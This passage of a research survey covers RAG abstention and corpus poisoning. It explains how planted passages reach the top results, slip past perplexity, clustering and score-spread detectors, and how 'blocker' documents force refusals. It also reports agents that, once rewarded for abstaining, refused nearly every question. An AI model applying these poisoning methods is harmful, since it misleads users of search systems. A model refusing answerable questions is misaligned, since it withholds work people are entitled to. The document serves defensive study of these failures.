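Most of the remaining mistakes were answers that claimed more than the material supported. For example, a passage saying that "many job sites prohibit bots" became a flat "no". With Claude Haiku as the judge, such additions appeared in 2% of the covered parts of its own answers and 8% of Llama's. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 judging the same answers, the figures were 17% and 19%.

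## Experiments with false passages and poisoned collections

A model can in principle notice when no passage contains the answer, but this gap is absent when a passage gives a wrong answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) compares the two situations on the same questions, using the GRAB-RAG benchmark.

### One question, four sets of passages

GRAB-RAG has 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA. The model always gets five passages, in one of four conditions:

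- Supportive: all five places hold passages known to support the answer, repeated where there are too few.
- Degraded: three places hold such passages, and two hold highly ranked passages without the answer.
- Missing: all five places hold highly ranked passages without the answer.
- Misleading: one supporting passage now gives a false answer, and the other four passages give none.

A program makes the false passages by swapping the answer for something of the same type. In a passage about the president of India, for example, "Jaime Jarrín" replaces "Ram Nath Kovind". The program found a clean swap for 532 of the 1,000 questions. In a sample of 200 edited passages, 13% made no sense, such as one that replaced the Dutch Empire with a brewery. Leaving these out hardly changed the results.

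Setiawan tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. When told to abstain if the passages lacked enough information, they answered at most 1% of the questions with missing evidence. With misleading evidence they answered 41.6% on average, and the rate ranged from 13.6% for Phi-4-mini on HotpotQA to 74.3% for Llama 3.1 on Natural Questions. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted false answer and 3% were correct. All three models abstained more often on HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that a false name there often breaks the chain of facts, which a model can detect without knowing the correct answer.

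The table shows how often the models answered under each instruction or check, averaged over models and question sets.

| Instruction or check | Misleading | Degraded | Supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only from the passages | 58.2% | 91.4% | 91.7% |
| Abstain if information is lacking | 41.6% | 79.0% | 79.3% |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 76.0% | 78.5% |
| Compare the answer with the closed-book answer | 13.3% | 32.9% | 33.4% |
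| Test the passages against the closed-book answer | 14.0% | 41.3% | 54.7% |

The second and third instructions have the model check whether the passages contain enough information, and a false passage meets that condition. The last two rows add a second step to the abstention instruction. In one, the system abstains if the model's closed-book answer is confident and differs from its answer based on the passages. In the other, it abstains if an entailment model finds that at least one passage contradicts a confident closed-book answer.

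Both checks are expensive. Among questions that a model had answered correctly from supportive passages, the first check threw away 49.8% of the answers and the second 31.0%. They also don't separate true passages from false ones very well. Compared with the abstention instruction alone, the first check removed 68% of the answers based on misleading evidence and 58% of those based on degraded evidence. The second removed 66% and 48%. (This comparison is rough, because the misleading condition covers only the 532 questions.)

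This is because the models' closed-book answers were right for only 12% of the 532 questions, so a conflict usually meant that the closed-book answer was wrong. A larger model would answer more questions correctly from memory, and the checks might then work better. But an agent often searches because the model can't answer from memory, and in those cases a closed-book answer can't expose a false passage.

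The near-perfect abstention on missing evidence seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, whose 12 models answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence under a similar instruction. The results probably differ mainly because the researchers removed evidence in different ways. Setiawan removed every supporting passage and filled all five places with passages that lacked the answer, while Chen and colleagues used near misses, such as a chain with one link removed. The 1% figure is therefore weak evidence of how models handle near misses. Setiawan's models also had to state a decision, "answer" or "abstain", before anything else, which may have helped them abstain.

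### Altering passages after retrieval

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) kept the retriever unchanged and altered the passages before the model read them. A compressed Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) read three passages about well-known subjects, some of which a program had edited by swapping names, changing numbers or inserting negations. The middle column gives the share of previously correct answers that were no longer correct.

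| Passages altered | Correct answers lost | Model abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 62.9% |

The lost answers include refusals, so the 72.0% is not the rate of false answers. With all three passages altered, the model mostly declined to answer, which is what a developer would want. It repeated an altered value in 23.5% of cases with two altered passages and in 15.2% with three. The edits sometimes contradicted each other (in an earlier run, the altered text placed the Eiffel Tower in "Madrid, Germany"), which may have made the model more likely to refuse than if the false information had been consistent. The experiment used only 37 different questions, and the 95% interval for the 72.0% runs from 52% to 92%.

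A control condition counts against using a rise in refusals as a sign of tampering, which an earlier version of the paper had suggested. Given three true but irrelevant passages, the model abstained in all 147 runs. It had answered 83.7% of the questions correctly without passages, but the prompt for the irrelevant passages instructed it to use only their content. Refusals therefore can't be used to tell altered passages from irrelevant ones. A refusal also doesn't show that the model rejected the false value, because 57.6% of the answers that repeated an altered value also included a statement that the information was insufficient.

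Fasolino also withdrew an earlier ranking of the three kinds of edit, because they had never been tested at equal strength. The program often found nothing to change. When set to alter a number in all three passages, it did so only 6% of the time.

### Planting passages in a collection

Corpus poisoning is harder for the attacker than tampering, because the retriever has to return the planted passage. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* that dense retrievers can be poisoned on a large scale. They tuned 50 passages on Natural Questions and added them to a collection of financial documents. At least one of these passages appeared in the top 20 results for 94% of the financial questions. The attack had no effect on BM25, and the text was so unnatural that simple filters could find it.

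PoisonedRAG, by Zou and colleagues, instead targets chosen questions, using readable passages that state a false answer. Setiawan notes that with five passages per question, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) repeated the attack and gave the model each planted passage without the other four. In 91 of the 92 successful cases on Natural Questions, at least one passage was enough to produce the attacker's answer.

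Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2025) describe an attack with a different aim in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*. It produces documents that a dense retriever scores as highly relevant but that contain no useful information, and the attacker doesn't need to know what users will ask. An agent that receives these documents lacks evidence even though their retrieval scores are high.

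Planted text has become harder to recognise. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), ten annotators with research experience flagged as suspicious 83.3% of planted documents of a kind dating from 2023, 56.7% of PoisonedRAG's and 14.7% of a newer kind. Perplexity filters also struggle to detect newer planted text. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) report an average perplexity of 143 for ordinary documents and 989 for garbled planted text aimed at one dense retriever. Two kinds of readable planted text scored 119 and 74 on the same questions. A filter that removed the text with the highest perplexity would tend to remove genuine documents before these.

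In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much poisoning damages the ranking itself. They planted five documents for each query in two small public collections, SciFact and NFCorpus, and computed nDCG, which scores the top ten results from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to higher-ranked results. On SciFact, nDCG fell from 0.66 to 0.26 with BM25 and from 0.71 to 0.27 with a dense retriever, although the five documents made up only 0.1% of the collection. BM25's immunity in 2023 was evidently specific to the attack used then.

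Two of their findings matter especially for search agents. With a retriever that combined word matching and embeddings, 55% of the SciFact queries still had a relevant document in the top ten, always alongside a planted one. For those queries, dropping the planted document would be better than abstaining. The attacker also doesn't need to know the exact query, which an agent writes during its search. On longer queries, planted documents that used only a fifth of the query's main words still reached the top ten 40% of the time.

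### Score predictors with one planted passage, and with five

Nobody seems to have published a test of NQC, A-Pair-Ratio or any other named QPP predictor on a poisoned collection, so most conclusions about how they behave on one have to come from their formulas.

Two more lists extend the earlier invented example. In list D, one planted passage ranks above four useless results, with scores of 19, 8.1, 8.0, 7.8 and 7.6. In list E, all five passages are planted, with scores of 19.2, 19.1, 19.0, 18.9 and 18.8. The corpus score is 6 throughout.

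| Predictor | A: good search | B: nothing relevant | C: five good passages | D: one planted | E: five planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxScore | 18 | 8.2 | 18.2 | 19 | 19.2 |
| WIG | 5.4 | 1.9 | 11.9 | 4.1 | 13.0 |
| NQC | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| SMV | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.02 |

Lists D and E look much like lists A and C, respectively, and D's NQC is slightly higher than A's. A planted passage affects these predictors the way a good one does because it has the property they measure, a high score for the query.

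Dahal and Xiong come closest to a direct test. They built poisoning detectors from two statistics of the top five scores, the gap and the dispersion. The dispersion is close to NQC without the corpus score. The system abstains if a detector's value is above a threshold that flags 1% of clean searches. The table shows how many of the answers containing the attacker's target each detector stopped.

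| Detector | HotpotQA, one planted | HotpotQA, five planted | Natural Questions, one planted | Natural Questions, five planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score gap | 59 of 60 | 0 of 96 | 32 of 64 | 1 of 92 |
| Score dispersion | 59 of 60 | 0 of 96 | 36 of 64 | 1 of 92 |

The gap detector also failed with five planted passages when Mistral 7B replaced Llama 3 as the answering model. On HotpotQA, it stopped 78 of 80 such answers with one planted passage and none of 100 with five.

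Dahal and Xiong treat a wide spread of scores as a warning sign, whereas under NQC it predicts success. On HotpotQA, a single planted passage nearly always produced a wider spread than 99% of clean searches, so a predictor that rewards spread would have ranked these searches among the best. This conclusion about NQC is an inference, though it follows directly from the measured spreads. With five planted passages the scores are presumably flat, as in list E. A rule that abstains when NQC is low would then stop the attack by accident, but it would also block easy questions like list C's.

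A developer might try to combine the two readings by rejecting lists whose spread is either very low or very high. This fails in the invented example because A and D are almost the same. It might work for a dense retriever whose good searches rarely have one passage far ahead of the rest, which appears to be the case on HotpotQA. On Natural Questions, the upper limit would still miss about half of the successful attacks.

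### The other predictors

Embedding predictors probably fail in the same way. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) points out that planted documents often lie very close to the query in embedding space. Passages written for the same question also tend to resemble one another. Both tendencies would shrink the box volume and raise A-Pair-Ratio, and both changes would be read as signs of successful retrieval. Some poisoning filters delete groups of unusually similar passages, so they too treat similarity as a warning, whereas QPP treats it as a good sign.

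The table covers a readable passage that states a false answer.

| Predictor | Likely effect of the planted passage | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Average IDF, SCQ, VAR | Almost none | Inference from the formulas |
| Clarity | No warning, since the passage uses the subject's vocabulary | Inference |
| MaxScore, WIG | Search looks better | Inference |
| Score gap, NQC, SMV | Looks better with one planted passage, worse when they fill the list | Measured for gap and dispersion by Dahal and Xiong; inference for the rest |
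| Box volume, A-Pair-Ratio | Looks better | Inference |
| REF, noise in the query | Looks stable if the passage stays on top | Inference |
| BERT-QPP, QPP-GenRE | Looks better, since the passage is relevant | Inference |
| Sufficiency checks | Evidence looks sufficient | Measured for prompted models by Setiawan; inference for RINSE |
| Answer perplexity, semantic entropy | Looks better if the model adopts the false answer | Inference |
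| Conflict with the closed-book answer | Can give a warning, but only if the model has a confident answer | Measured by Setiawan |

An attack barely changes word statistics because it needs so few documents. If 1,000 passages out of a million contain a word, adding five more lowers its IDF from 3 to 2.998. These predictors therefore give almost the same score with or without the false passages, so the attack can't distort their scores and they can't detect it.

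Rewording the query might help an agent detect some planted passages. A passage written for one wording may not come up under another, so the agent would see the results change. However, the partial-match results of Sung and colleagues suggest that many planted documents would survive a mild rewording. Planted documents of the 2023 kind also came up for thousands of questions their makers had never seen.

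Predictors that read the text should do much better against the uninformative documents that Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues describe. A model used to check whether a document answers the question should reject a nonsensical one, however high its score. These predictors have no such advantage against fluent false passages. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of "The capital of France is Berlin", which is relevant to a question about France's capital. They argue that no defence at the retrieval stage can identify such a passage, because retrievers encode similarity of meaning and nothing about how the model will use the text.

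### Planted documents that cause refusals

An attacker may want a system to give no answer instead of a false one. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) showed that a single planted "blocker" document can make a system refuse to answer a chosen question. The paper's main new method for producing these documents required only the ability to query the system, but the documents were easy to detect.

Strict abstention rules probably make this attack easier. Fasolino's model, which had to answer only from its passages, abstained whenever they were irrelevant, even on questions it could answer from memory. An attacker who filled the top ranks with uninformative documents might get the same result without including any instruction to refuse. This too is an inference, because no experiment here combined such an attack with a strict abstention rule.

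A detector can also help an attacker by denying the user an answer. Dahal and Xiong's system abstained whenever their detectors fired. As a result, in 59 of the 60 HotpotQA cases where a single planted passage would have put the attacker's target into the answer, the user got no answer. Abstaining does less harm than giving a false answer, but removing the suspect passage and reassessing the rest would often be better still. When the score gap is large, the suspect is easy to identify because it is the top-ranked passage.

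If a system abstained based on NQC, an attacker could also make it refuse to answer by filling the list with passages of nearly equal score, as in list E. Tests that count only how many false answers a defence prevents would record that refusal as a success.

### Filters that remove suspect passages

Detection rates mean little without false-alarm rates. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) surveyed 21 published evaluations of poisoning defences and found that 12 gave no false-alarm rate at the threshold the defence used. They then compared ten defences on the same retrieved passages.

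Kumar and Sahaym also found a flaw in the usual test passages. PoisonedRAG's released program copies the target question word for word into every planted passage, and at least eight of the 21 evaluations used passages like that. A filter can detect such passages just by looking for the question. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the question, 93% of the passages were still retrieved for their target questions. The table shows the share of planted passages that each filter missed on Natural Questions and the share of good passages it wrongly removed.

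| Filter and what it looks for | Missed, with question | Wrongly removed | Missed, without question | Wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity: unexpected text | 100% | 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% |
| RAGuard: uneven perplexity, unusual similarity to the query | 19.1% | 6.5% | 76.3% | 6.1% |
| TrustRAG, first stage: clusters of similar passages | 0% | 14.9% | 7.0% | 15.3% |
| RAGDefender: clusters and shared terms | 4.5% | 2.5% | 17.2% | 11.7% |
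| Duplicate check: near-copies | 67.8% | 0.5% | 98.9% | 0.9% |
| Contradiction check: passages that disagree | 93.5% | 45.8% | 86.6% | 38.8% |

The two filters that look for clusters worked best, but they depend on the attacker planting several similar passages and on the good passages differing from one another. On financial documents, TrustRAG's first stage removed 66.5% of the good passages, perhaps because financial reports are so similar.

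A filter can perform worse in later tests than in the paper that introduced it. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025), which introduced RAGDefender, reports that the filter caught 97% of planted passages with no false positives. When Kumar and Sahaym ran its released code on PoisonedRAG's passages, it removed 88% of the planted passages and 5% of the good ones from lists of ten. With lists of five, it removed 71% of the planted passages and 24% of the good ones. The tests used different data, so the original figure may still be correct, but it did not hold for PoisonedRAG's passages.

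RAGuard wrongly removed 6.5% of good passages. At that rate, if errors are independent, an agent that should have read five good passages would lose at least one of them in about 29% of searches. Losing one could break a chain of facts that was complete before filtering.

A filter can also fail because its threshold no longer suits the passages it is scoring. Kumar and Sahaym trained a filter that missed no planted passages in a medical collection. When they changed the length of the planted passages without changing the false claim, its AUROC was still 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of them at its fixed threshold. With a new threshold chosen to allow 5% false alarms, it would have missed 32.1%. A predictor moved to a new collection can fail in the same way, still ranking cases mostly correctly but with the wrong threshold. With planted passages, however, an opponent can cause the shift on purpose,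 and the developer has no labelled examples of the new attack from which to choose another threshold.

Filtering out documents that copy the query can also harm clean searches. Sung and colleagues tested a filter that rejects any document containing nearly all of the query's important words. It removed every planted document that repeated the whole query. On clean searches, it lowered nDCG only slightly on SciFact, from 0.465 to 0.440, but halved it on NFCorpus, from 0.267 to 0.134. NFCorpus queries average only about two and a half main words, so many genuine documents contain them all.

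Some defences change how the model uses the passages instead. Dahal and Xiong added an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence. With one planted passage, the share of answers that endorsed the attacker's claim, as rated by a language-model judge, rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. The full TrustRAG system, which filters passages and then uses the model's memory to settle conflicts, lowered the HotpotQA figure to 11%. Its effect on ordinary questions is unclear, because the judge could not classify 147 of TrustRAG's 200 answers to clean HotpotQA questions as correct or incorrect.

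The result here also depends on the measure. The usual test checks whether the attacker's target appears anywhere in the answer. By that test, TrustRAG had no net effect on HotpotQA with one planted passage, since it prevented 20 such answers and introduced 20 new ones. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of answers and confirmed 16 of the preventions but only 6 of the introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the answer mentioned the target while doubting or rejecting it.

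Checks at the answering stage can also be slow. One check in *RAGuard* (2026), a different system from the filter in the table, needs six model calls for a question with five passages. At that rate, an agent that searches ten times would need 60 calls.

### Agreement between passages and behaviour across queries

The contradiction check did worst of all the methods in the table. It compares the passages in pairs and keeps the largest group in which none contradict each other. But the attack planted up to five passages with the same false answer among ten candidates, so the planted passages may often have been the largest consistent group. The check would then keep them and discard the passages with the correct answer.

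Agreement is good evidence only if the passages have independent origins, and a filter that uses only text can't distinguish five pages by five authors from five pages by one. Kumar and Sahaym attached a source to every document in their experiment, which separated planted from genuine documents perfectly, but they don't count this as a detection result because they had assigned the sources themselves. Setiawan leaves testing agreement across passages, and a second independent retrieval, to future work. An agent could run that second retrieval on a collection that the same attacker is unlikely to control, but none of these experiments measured how well that works or how often honest sources would disagree. Disagreement may be common, since a study that Setiawan cites found conflicting information in about a quarter of contexts retrieved from the web.

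By contrast, the detector in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) treats an answer that recurs across the retrieved documents as a sign of poisoning. It raised more false alarms when the system retrieved more documents, probably because ordinary documents had more chances to overlap with the answer. A well-known fact would also recur in unpoisoned documents, so an agent can't decide whether to trust a claim from repetition alone.

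Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, looks at how a document behaves over many queries. Some planted documents come up for the queries the attacker cares about and stay hidden otherwise. The detector computes

QPD(d) = S / (S + B)

where S is how often document d comes up for sensitive queries and B is how often it comes up for ordinary ones. A document with nine sensitive appearances and one ordinary one scores 0.9. With a threshold that flagged one genuine document in 10,000, this caught 66.7% of the planted documents among Wikipedia articles, but only 16.7% in a collection of posts about computer security. Genuine security posts presumably also come up mainly for sensitive queries, which makes planted ones harder to pick out.

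That false-alarm rate is far lower than any filter's in the table, but in a collection as large as the 67,941 security posts, it still produces about seven false alarms. If the collection held ten planted documents, the detector would catch one or two, and a reviewer would have to separate those from the seven false alarms.

The method also requires a record of past queries and a decision about which are sensitive. The owner of a private index could provide both and run the check in the background, before any agent reads the documents. An agent that uses a commercial search tool sees only its own queries, and usually only a few for each question.

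By contrast, the 2023 kind of planted passage comes up for a great many unrelated questions. The RMIT team's 2005 idea of finding documents that surface for randomly generated queries might catch these passages. To cover both kinds, a developer would have to test for documents that come up too widely and for those that come up too selectively, and accept false alarms from both tests.

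## Experiments in which a predictor decides what the system does

In the experiments below, a prediction determines whether the system uses the retrieved passages, which query it sends, whether it searches again or whether it answers at all, so a wrong prediction can make the system perform worse.

### Using the passages or ignoring them

Dado and colleagues used three of their RAG gain predictors as selectors. The system searches for every question. If the predicted gain is above zero, it answers with the passages, and otherwise it gives the closed-book answer. The researchers compared each selector with always using the passages and with a perfect selector, which picks the better of the two answers every time. When Llama answered Natural Questions with BM25 passages, for example, the average quality under the cross-encoder measure was 0.345 with the passages always on and 0.448 with a perfect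 selector. Bert-Gen, which reads both answers, reached 0.408, so it recovered 61% of the gap:

(0.408 − 0.345) / (0.448 − 0.345) = 0.61

The table shows the share of the gap that each selector recovered. For each retriever, the share is averaged over 18 combinations of model, question set and quality measure. A negative share means the selector did worse than always using the passages.

| Selector | BM25: average | BM25: range | E5: average | E5: range |
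|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bert-Ret | 17% | 0% to 54% | 2% | −10% to 15% |
| Internal Prober | 32% | 4% to 60% | 12% | −4% to 33% |
| Bert-Gen with both answers | 53% | 22% to 84% | 44% | −6% to 82% |

The selectors helped less with E5, the stronger retriever. Dado and colleagues explain that BM25 returns more distracting passages, so there is more to gain from ignoring them. Improving the retriever can also help more than any selector. With Falcon on Natural Questions, always using E5's passages gave better answers on all three quality measures than using a perfect selector with BM25.

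Some of the gap can be recovered without a predictor. Under the entailment measure, Llama answered Natural Questions better from memory than with BM25 passages. Bert-Ret recovered 54% of the gap in this setting, its best result, but a system that never used the passages would have recovered 53%.

The researchers also scored each selector with the measure it was trained to predict. When GPT-4o instead judged the answers Falcon gave using BM25 retrieval, the Internal Prober recovered 5% to 32% of the gap and Bert-Gen recovered −19% to 27%. On HotpotQA, the Bert-Gen trained on embedding similarity recovered half of the gap by its own measure, but did worse than always using the passages when GPT-4o scored the answers. It had probably learned something about the measure that has little to do with whether an answer is right.

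None of these selectors can abstain. If both answers are wrong, even the perfect selector gives the user a wrong answer.

### Choosing among rewritten queries

A search agent has to decide how to word its next query. *Can QPP Choose the Right Query Variant?* tests whether a predictor can make that choice, on 56 questions and a collection of over 138 million web passages. GPT-4o wrote 30 rewrites of each question using six methods, some of which add background or an invented answer document to the query. The system ran only the version the predictor scored highest, and a language model answered from the top five passages. Human assessors had listed the facts a good answer needs, and the answer scores below measure how well the answers covered the vital ones. The ranking scores are nDCG for the top five results.

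| How the system chose the query | BM25: ranking | BM25: answer | Dense: ranking | Dense: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the original | 0.285 | 0.227 | 0.557 | 0.328 |
| Always the same rewriting method (the best one) | 0.387 | 0.349 | 0.520 | 0.375 |
| Highest maximum IDF | 0.360 | 0.377 | 0.532 | 0.386 |
| Highest NQC | 0.331 | 0.355 | 0.580 | 0.321 |
| Perfect choice of ranking | 0.644 | 0.344 | 0.723 | 0.354 |
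| Perfect choice of answer | 0.374 | 0.536 | 0.571 | 0.569 |

The best ranking often did not give the best answer. With BM25, always picking the best ranking gave an answer score of 0.344, lower than the 0.377 from picking the query with the rarest word. With the dense retriever, NQC's correlation across the rewrites was 0.33 with ranking quality but almost zero with answer quality.

One possible reason is that the answering model seems to have received the rewritten query as well as the passages. If GPT-4o had put facts from its own memory into the rewrite, the answer could improve even if the passages didn't. Those facts wouldn't count as evidence for an agent that must rely on what it retrieves. This would also help explain why rare words were such a good sign, since rewrites full of specific facts contain many rare words. Giving the answering model the original question in every case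 would test this explanation.

Most of the improvement came from rewriting, not from the predictor. With BM25, always using the best rewriting method raised the answer score from 0.227 to 0.349. Choosing by maximum IDF added only another 0.028, which could easily be chance with 56 questions. The score for a perfect choice of answer also partly reflects luck, because it takes the best of 31 scores. The version of WIG that subtracts a corpus score had the same results as the original query in every column, so it apparently never chose a rewrite.

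### Correcting a bad search

In 2024, Yan and colleagues proposed Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation (CRAG), an early system that judged its own search results to decide what to do next. A small model scores each passage's relevance to the question, and the system compares the scores with two thresholds. If any passage scores above the upper threshold, the system keeps the results and removes the irrelevant parts. If every passage scores below the lower one, it discards the results and searches the web. Otherwise, it combines the filtered passages with web results. CRAG can change its source, but it always gives an answer.

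Two other designs from the same period make the decision differently. Self-RAG trains the answering model itself both to decide when to retrieve and to evaluate what it retrieves. Adaptive-RAG chooses a search strategy from the question alone. Dado and colleagues point out that it therefore can't take the quality of the results into account.

A common later approach is to ask the answering model whether its passages are sufficient and let it search again if they aren't. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with 27 models and 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. Of these, 300 are about things added to the game after the date of the searchable collection. One asks how many armour points copper horse armour gives, but the retrieved pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour, so the model should say that it lacks the information. Qwen3 32B instead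 replied that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and would give 0 points, which the paper counts as a failure to abstain.

A single search raised correct abstention in 38 of 40 set-ups compared with no search. Letting the model judge its passages and search up to twice more then lowered correct abstention in 30 of the 40, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Adding query rewriting and reranking also lowered correct abstention for all 12 models tested. These extra steps may have brought in more passages that looked relevant but lacked the answer. A developer who adds a correction loop should therefore measure what the agent does when every attempt fails, as well as how often another attempt succeeds.

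Filtering also can't restore a passage that the retriever never returned. *EchoSpec* tests this by adding paraphrased copies of a false claim to Wikipedia while leaving the page with the true answer in place. Three agents retrieved the true page for 53% to 72% of the questions they had previously answered correctly when there was one copy, and for 20% to 31% when there were eight. With eight copies, the agents adopted the false claim in 25% to 34% of cases when they found the true page, and in 70% to 85% when they didn't. Search-R1 still adopted the false claim for 55.5% of these questions when forced to search at least three times. More searches help only if the agent looks for something different, such as the page about an intermediate person or place in the chain.

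### From a score to a rule for abstaining

The simplest rule is to abstain when the predictor's score falls below a threshold. Suppose 200 of 1,000 searches fail, and the rule flags 60% of the failures and 15% of the successes. It flags 120 failures and 120 successes, so half of its 240 warnings are wrong. The system answers from the remaining 760 searches, of which 80 failed, so the failure rate among the searches it uses drops from 20% to 10.5%.

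Moving the threshold changes both coverage, the share of searches that the system answers from, and risk, the failure rate among those searches. The table adds a looser and a stricter threshold to the invented example.

| Threshold | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 200 | 0 of 800 | 100% | 20% |
| Loose | 60 of 200 | 32 of 800 | 90.8% | 15.4% |
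| Middle | 120 of 200 | 120 of 800 | 76% | 10.5% |
| Strict | 170 of 200 | 320 of 800 | 51% | 5.9% |

A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every possible threshold. Researchers summarise it by the area under the curve, where smaller is better, or by the highest coverage that keeps risk below a limit. In question answering, risk usually means the share of given answers that are wrong, which differs from the share of searches that failed.

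The curve doesn't say which threshold to use, because that depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. If p is the chance of being right, answering is worth p − (1 − p)λ on average, so the system should answer only when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

*EchoSpec* uses this rule. If wrong answers are as bad as correct ones are good (λ = 1), the system should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. If every successful search in the example gives a correct answer and every failed search gives a wrong one, answering everything scores 800 − 200λ points and the middle threshold scores 680 − 80λ. The middle threshold is therefore better only if λ is above 1. The strict threshold scores higher than the middle one only if λ is above 4, because it rejects 200 more good searches to catch 50 more failures.

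A warning can be less accurate if the agent responds to it by searching again instead of abstaining. Each of the 120 false alarms would then lead to an extra search rather than a lost answer, provided that the new results don't mislead the agent.

A system can also use more than one threshold. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues measure the model's uncertainty without passages and how much the passages change it. The system uses these measurements to choose between answering from memory and answering from the passages, and may abstain only if neither seems to contain the answer. They tested it with ten irrelevant passages per question. With a single threshold, a model without refusal training refused 77% of the questions it should have answered. The two-stage rule cut this to 28% and raised the share of responses that were either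 correct answers or proper refusals from 44% to 52%.

This test had no useful passages, so it doesn't show how often the rule would wrongly ignore good ones. Each uncertainty estimate requires sampling 16 answers, so measuring uncertainty both with and without passages would take 32 answers per question. The researchers chose the thresholds on a development set, and such thresholds can be wrong when the retriever or subject changes.

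Conformal calibration replaces that trial and error with a calculation. Veselý used it to keep the right page among the results, but a developer could also use it to limit how many failed searches get through. Suppose the developer has 199 failed searches, each with a predictor score, and wants to let through at most 10% of future failures. The developer sets the threshold at the 180th lowest score. A new failure's score is equally likely to take any of the 200 positions among these scores, and only the top 20 are above the threshold, so the chance of letting it through is at most 10%.

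Like Veselý's guarantee, this one holds only if new cases come from the same source as the old ones. An agent easily breaks this assumption because its third query depends on what the first two returned, so a threshold calibrated on first queries may not suit the third. An attacker who plants passages breaks it on purpose. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, so a predictor that gave random scores would satisfy it by rejecting about 90% of all searches.

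### Rewarding a model for abstaining

The alternative to an external rule is to train the model to abstain. In reinforcement learning, the obvious method is to give abstaining a small fixed reward, between the rewards for a wrong answer and a correct one. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, tried this on an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for abstaining. The agent ended up refusing 99.9% of questions, even though answering has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is above 5%.

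*EchoSpec* points to a likely cause in the training method. GRPO, a common method for search agents, has the model attempt each question several times and computes

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

for each attempt. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely. Suppose that eight attempts at a hard question include two abstentions and six wrong answers. The abstentions get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong answers −0.58, whether the rewards differ by 0.05 or by 5, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the difference. Early in training, when most attempts fail, even a tiny reward for abstaining therefore pushes hard towards refusal. With this division and a penalty of 0.1 for wrong answers, agents refused 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 training steps. *EchoSpec* subtracts the group mean but leaves out the division.

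Zhang and colleagues' own remedy, AWA-RL, adjusts the reward to each question. They first estimate p, the share of attempts in which an ordinary version of the agent answers the question correctly, and then set the basic reward for abstaining to

1 − p^γ

where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.2, a question the agent gets right 30% of the time has an abstention reward of 0.21, so trying to answer pays better. At 5%, the reward is 0.45 and abstaining pays better. A further adjustment lowers the reward if the agent refuses more often than expected.

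*BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) makes the decision during training. The agent attempts each question eight times, and "I don't know" earns a reward of 0.5 only if none of the attempts is correct. Early in training, this reward is mostly switched off so that the agent learns to search first. Later, it is withheld from questions on which the agent is still trying many different answers. Without the condition that every attempt must fail, a 3-billion-parameter version refused to answer 53% of questions, and its accuracy was 31% instead of 45%.

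The table gives outcomes per 100 questions for agents based on Qwen2.5-7B. The two studies used different test sets, so the figures are comparable only within each study.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: no reward for abstaining | 55.2 | 43.6 | 1.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues: fixed reward of 0.2 | 48.8 | 27.3 | 23.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues: AWA-RL | 52.9 | 27.9 | 19.2 |
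| Liu and colleagues: ordinary training | 51.7 | 48.3 | 0 |
| Liu and colleagues: BAPO | 50.5 | 35.9 | 13.6 |

AWA-RL avoided about 16 wrong answers at the cost of 2 correct ones, and BAPO avoided about 12 at the cost of 1. Few of the thresholds in this report offer such a good exchange. (The AWA-RL agent had first learned from a stronger model's searches, which is also why a fixed reward didn't make it collapse.)

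Some rewards target the search itself. *EchoSpec* adds a bonus when the agent retrieves the page with the answer or the pages leading to it. The bonus is the same whether the agent then answers or abstains, so it encourages better searching without favouring either. It made little difference to agents that had first learned from a larger model's searches, but in agents that hadn't, it reduced the adoption of a false claim with eight copies from 56.0% to 51.5%. *SAAS* (2026) instead penalises unnecessary searches, but only when the final answer is fully correct, so an agent can't gain by giving up early. Such rewards can only be computed if it is known in advance which pages contain the answer or how many searches a question takes, so they can be used on training questions but not on users' questions.

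### Does the model learn about the question or the passages?

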